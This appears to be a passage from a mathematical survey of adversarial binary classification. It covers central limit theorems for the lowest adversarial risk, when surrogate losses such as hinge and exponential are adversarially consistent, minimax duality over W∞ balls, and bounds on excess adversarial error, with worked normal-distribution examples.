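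The lowest achievable adversarial risk computed from a sample varies from sample to sample, so a standard error would be useful. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove central limit theorems for an adversary with a penalty on moves instead of a fixed budget. The penalty must be strictly convex and grow faster than linearly with distance, as (d/ε)ᵖ does for p > 1. As p grows, this penalty approaches the fixed budget ε, except for moves of length exactly ε.

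Their first theorem states that √n times the difference between the lowest risk on the sample and its expected value approaches a normal distribution. The variance of this distribution equals the variance of g(X, Y) for a single labelled example, where g solves the dual problem and has much the same role as ψ. The theorem does not cover the difference between that expected value and the true lowest risk. A second theorem is centred at a population value, but it requires adding random noise to the data, so it describes the lowest risk of the noisy distribution.

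Both theorems require a unique dual solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, unless the best attack pairs all of one class with all of the other. In that case, adding a constant to g on one class and subtracting it on the other does not affect the risk but changes the variance, because the number of examples from each class is random.

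They also bound how much worse a classifier performs if it is optimal for the sample instead of the true distribution. The excess risk is at most a constant times the W₁ distance between the sample and the true distribution, with the label counted as part of the data. In high dimensions, this distance shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, so the bound is of little use for images.

Kim and Kwon exclude the fixed budget because an arbitrarily small change in one input can make the lowest risk jump. Suppose three equally likely inputs, one per class, are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, and ε = 1. The adversary can move all three to the origin, so the lowest risk is ⅔. If the third input is even slightly further left, the adversary can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the lowest risk drops to ⅓.

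The example proves that the risk is discontinuous, but it doesn't rule out a central limit theorem for fixed budgets. A random sample from this distribution contains only the three original points, in varying proportions, so the jump never occurs. For data with finitely many possible values, the lowest risk of a two-class problem is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of the observed frequencies. If a single set of errors attains this minimum for the true distribution, the lowest risk on a sample of n points is approximately normal around the true lowest risk R, with standard error √(R(1 − R)/n).

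If several sets of errors tie, the limiting distribution is no longer normal. Suppose the six points 0, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 9 of the matching example are equally likely and we draw n labelled examples from them. For each of the two pairs, the best classifier for the sample accepts errors on whichever point is rarer in the sample. The sample value therefore falls below ⅓ by about 0.46/√n on average. At n = 10,000 this bias is 0.0046, about as large as the standard error would be without a tie.

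## Surrogate losses and the dual problem over W∞ balls

The results so far concern the 0-1 loss, which is unsuitable for gradient-based training because its gradient is zero wherever it exists. A network computes a score f(x), and the classifier predicts class 1 where the score is positive and class 0 elsewhere. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss φ(s), where s is f(x) for an input of class 1 and −f(x) for an input of class 0, so a large s means a confident correct prediction. Common choices, all convex, are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), the exponential loss exp(−s) and the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−s)).

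Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the class distributions multiplied by their shares of the data. The adversarial surrogate risk of f is

∫ sup φ(f(x′)) dμ₁(x) + ∫ sup φ(−f(x′)) dμ₀(x),

where each supremum runs over all x′ within ε of x. A loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution if every sequence of score functions that drives this risk to its lowest value also drives the adversarial error to its lowest value. It is adversarially consistent without qualification if this holds for every distribution. The theory assumes that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that φ(s) tends to 0 as s grows.

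### How a convex loss can fail

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative derivative at 0. The three losses above all satisfy this condition. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with an adversary, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* gives a short version of their counterexample. Let both classes be equally common and uniformly distributed on the same ball of diameter ε, so the adversary can move any input to any point of the ball. Let fₙ be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary moves class-0 inputs to the centre and class-1 inputs away from it. Every input then has loss φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. This limit is the minimum surrogate risk, because the classes have the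 same distribution and convexity gives ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) ≥ φ(0) for every s. But the adversary makes every answer wrong, so the adversarial error is 1 for every n, while a classifier that always answers 0 has an error of ½.

The surrogate risk barely registers these errors because the scores are so close to 0. To rule this out, a loss must make scores near 0 costly even when the two classes are equally likely. Write

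C(η) = the smallest value of ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s) over all s

for the lowest expected loss at a point where class 1 has probability η. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that φ is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if C(½) < φ(0). Convex losses have C(½) = φ(0) and therefore fail.

The ρ-margin loss falls linearly from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at s = ρ and is constant on either side. It satisfies the condition, since C(½) = ½ and φ(0) = 1. In the counterexample, its risk for fₙ is 1, twice the lowest possible value, so fₙ no longer approaches the minimum. However, this loss is harder to minimise by gradient descent, because its gradient is zero for every input with a score on the wrong side of 0.

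### The dual problem

Changing a score at one point can affect the loss of every input within ε of it, so one cannot minimise the adversarial surrogate risk point by point. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* removes this difficulty with a minimax theorem like the one for the 0-1 loss. In R^d, for any p₀ and p₁,

lowest adversarial surrogate risk = the maximum of ∫ C(η′) d(μ₀′ + μ₁′),

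where μ₀′ and μ₁′ range over the W∞ balls of radius ε around μ₀ and μ₁, and η′(x) is the probability of class 1 given an attacked input at x. Once the adversary has fixed its pair, the best score at x depends only on η′(x), and C(η′(x)) is the loss it leaves.

As with the 0-1 loss, the right side can't exceed the left. The reverse inequality is harder to prove because the risk need not be convex in f. Frank and Niles-Weed replace φ(f) and φ(−f) with separate functions h₁ and h₀, and require only that ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C(η) for all x and η. This relaxed problem is convex, and its minimum equals the maximum above by the Fenchel-Rockafellar duality theorem. They also show that the relaxation does not lower the minimum. For the exponential loss, the best h₁ and h₀ come from a single score function, and the same construction yields an optimal score function for every other loss.

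In the running example, with p₀ = N(−1, 1), p₁ = N(1, 1), equal priors and ε = 0.5, the pair N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1) attains the maximum for every loss.

| Loss | C(η) | Lowest risk without an adversary | Lowest risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 and ρ-margin | min(η, 1 − η) | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| Hinge | 2·min(η, 1 − η) | 0.317 | 0.617 |
| Exponential | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 0.607 | 0.882 |

### Optimal scores and optimal attacks

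A score function f and a pair (μ₀′, μ₁′) are both optimal exactly when they satisfy two complementary slackness conditions:

- The pair is a worst attack on f, so the expected loss under μ₀′ and μ₁′ equals the adversarial surrogate risk of f.
- At almost every attacked input, f(x) minimises ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s) for η = η′(x).

For the exponential loss, the minimising score is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). In the running example, this gives f(x) = x/2 under attack and f(x) = x without an adversary. Both scores put the threshold at 0, so they have the same adversarial error. Their surrogate risks under attack differ: x/2 has risk 0.882, while x has risk 1, the same as a score of 0 everywhere, which ignores the input.

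The function η̂ introduced earlier extends η′ to every point within reach of the data. In the optimal attack, the adversary moves each class-1 input to a point where η̂ is lowest within its reach, and each class-0 input to a point where η̂ is highest. In the running example, η̂(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) increases with x, so every input moves the full 0.5 towards the other class.

The slackness conditions hold for every pair of an optimal score function and an optimal attack. Any optimal attack is therefore a worst-case attack on every optimal score function. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this might explain why adversarial examples found for one network often fool another. The explanation applies to networks whose adversarial surrogate risk is close to the minimum, so it doesn't directly cover the ordinarily trained networks in which Szegedy and colleagues first observed the effect.

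Based on the theorem, they also suggest optimising the network and the attacked distributions together, whereas adversarial training searches for a new attack after each update of the network. They leave open how to compute the optimal attack.

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

A convex loss can still be adversarially consistent for a particular distribution. Frank found that this depends on whether the optimal region, the one with the lowest adversarial error, is unique up to degeneracy. Two optimal regions A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel region that contains A₁∩A₂ and lies inside A₁∪A₂ is also optimal. The optimal region is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent up to degeneracy.

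In the running example with ε = 0.5, the regions [0, ∞) and (0, ∞) are equivalent, since no other region lies between them. At ε = 1 the adversary can make the two classes coincide, so the empty region and the whole line both have the lowest possible error, ½. But the region {1}, which lies between them, has an error of 0.579, because the adversary can keep every class-1 input away from the point 1 and move some class-0 inputs onto it. The optimal region is therefore not unique up to degeneracy at ε = 1. For two normal distributions of equal variance, it is unique in this sense exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means.

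Frank proved that, when p₀ and p₁ have densities, the optimal region is unique up to degeneracy if and only if the tie region, where η′ = ½, has mass zero under some optimal attack. Under the same assumption, a convex loss with negative slope at 0 is adversarially consistent for the distribution if and only if the optimal region is unique in this sense.

If there are no ties, scores with near-minimal surrogate risk must stay away from 0 except on a small share of the attacked inputs, so the failure in the counterexample can't occur. If the optimal region is not unique, one can choose a non-optimal region between two optimal ones and assign scores of 1/n and −1/n inside the tie region to match it. The surrogate risk then tends to its minimum while the adversarial error stays above its own.

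For N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) with equal priors, the optimal region is unique up to degeneracy at every budget. This can fail when the priors are unequal. At ε = 0.5, the least favourable pair has a constant likelihood ratio of about 0.90 wherever |x| is below about 2.26. If class 1 is about 1.1 times as common as class 0, the two classes are equally likely throughout this interval under that pair. Answering 1 everywhere is then optimal, and so is answering 1 only outside the interval. Answering 1 everywhere except at the point 0 is worse, because class-1 inputs near 0 can move there and class-0 inputs are as exposed as before. Convex losses are therefore inconsistent at that one ratio of class sizes.

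Frank also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget even though the best region without an adversary is unique. Which well-behaved distributions guarantee uniqueness is an open question.

Without densities, only one direction of the theorem is known to hold. If some attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss leaves no mass in the tie region, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent. This covers every case where the lowest adversarial error is zero.

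*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* calls the ball counterexample fairly atypical, but finite training sets easily produce ties. Take one class-0 point at 1 and one class-1 point at 2, with ε = 0.5. The adversary can move both to 1.5, so the lowest hinge risk is 1 and the lowest error is ½. A score of 1/n below 1.5 and −1/n from 1.5 upwards has hinge risk 1 + 1/n under attack, which approaches the minimum as n grows, yet it mislabels both points even without an attack. Inconsistency means that such sequences exist, but gradient descent may not follow one.

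### How fast the error falls

A surrogate risk bound limits a classifier's excess adversarial error, the amount by which its adversarial error exceeds the lowest possible, in terms of its excess surrogate risk z. For the ρ-margin loss, the bound is z, because this loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and has the same lowest risk. The lowest risks are equal by duality, since both losses have the same C(η).

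*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proved linear bounds for other cases in 2025. The constant 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2.

| Assumption | Bound on the excess adversarial error |
|---|---|
| The lowest adversarial error is 0, and φ(0) > 0 | z/φ(0) |
| C(½) < φ(0) | 2.618·z/(φ(0) − C(½)) |
| Some attack optimal for φ keeps η′ at least a away from ½, and C(½ − a) < φ(0) | 2.618·z/(φ(0) − C(½ − a)) |

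These constants are not always the best possible. For the ρ-margin loss the second row gives 5.24·z, when z is enough.

An example in the paper illustrates the last row. Inputs are uniform on [−1 − δ, −δ] and [δ, 1 + δ], and class 1 has probability ¼ on the left interval and ¾ on the right. If ε ≤ δ, the adversary can't move an input past 0, so leaving the data alone is an optimal attack and a = ¼. The bound is 5.24·z for the hinge loss and 19.5·z for the exponential loss.

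In the running example, η′ comes arbitrarily close to ½ near the threshold, so none of these bounds applies to a convex loss. The paper also proves a bound for every distribution whose optimal region is unique up to degeneracy. This bound depends on how much probability mass lies where η′ is near ½ after the attack. For the hinge loss and two normal distributions of equal variance, the bound shrinks like √(z·ln(1/z)), but the constants are large. With class means at −0.5 and 0.5, variance 1 and ε = 0.25, a hinge risk within one millionth of the minimum guarantees only that the error is within 0.11 of its minimum.

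Without an adversary, the excess error under the hinge loss is never larger than z. The running example shows that the much slower rate under attack is not just a weakness of the proof. Let the score be −1 below −w and 1 above w, and in the strip from −w to w let it alternate on a very fine scale between tiny positive and tiny negative values. The adversary can then cause an error on every input it can move into the strip. The hinge risk hardly changes, because the two attacked classes are almost equally common near the threshold, so a score of 0 gives nearly the same average hinge loss there as a score of 1 or −1.

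| Half-width w of the strip | Excess hinge risk | Excess adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.000018 | 0.0035 |

When the excess hinge risk falls by a factor of 100, the excess error falls only by a factor of 10, so no linear bound can hold here. The general bound is tight up to its logarithm and constants.

Consistency and these bounds apply to classifiers whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum. For other classifiers, a lower surrogate risk need not mean a lower error. Le and colleagues proved that ranking classifiers by a loss always matches ranking them by worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 0.001 under attack on each of 100 well-separated inputs. Its error is 0 and its average logistic loss is 0.693. A second classifier has a margin of −0.001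 on 99 of the inputs and a very large margin on the last. Its error is 99%, but its average loss is lower, at 0.687. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher error.

### One attack for every loss

The convex duality of Frank and Niles-Weed gives the single attack, mentioned earlier, that is optimal for every surrogate loss. The theory of capacities leads to the same result. C(η) is always concave, so maximising the dual amounts to minimising an f-divergence, weighted if the priors are unequal. A least favourable pair minimises all of these divergences at once.

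*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* shows that an attack optimal for any consistent surrogate is also optimal for the 0-1 loss. The converse is false. In the running example, the midpoint pair from the previous section is optimal for the 0-1 and hinge losses but not for the exponential loss. The lowest exponential loss a classifier can achieve against this pair is about 0.82, compared with 0.882 against the shifted normal distributions.

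The two attacks have the same hinge dual value because, with equal priors, that value depends only on the minimum error at threshold 1. The exponential loss gives positive weight to every threshold. Since a least favourable pair attains the largest minimum error at every threshold, any other pair with the same exponential dual value must do so too. An attack that is optimal for the exponential loss is therefore least favourable in Huber and Strassen's sense, and hence optimal for every other surrogate loss and every ratio of class sizes. With equal priors, such an attack is a pair of distributions, one from each W∞ ball, with the smallest Hellinger distance between them.
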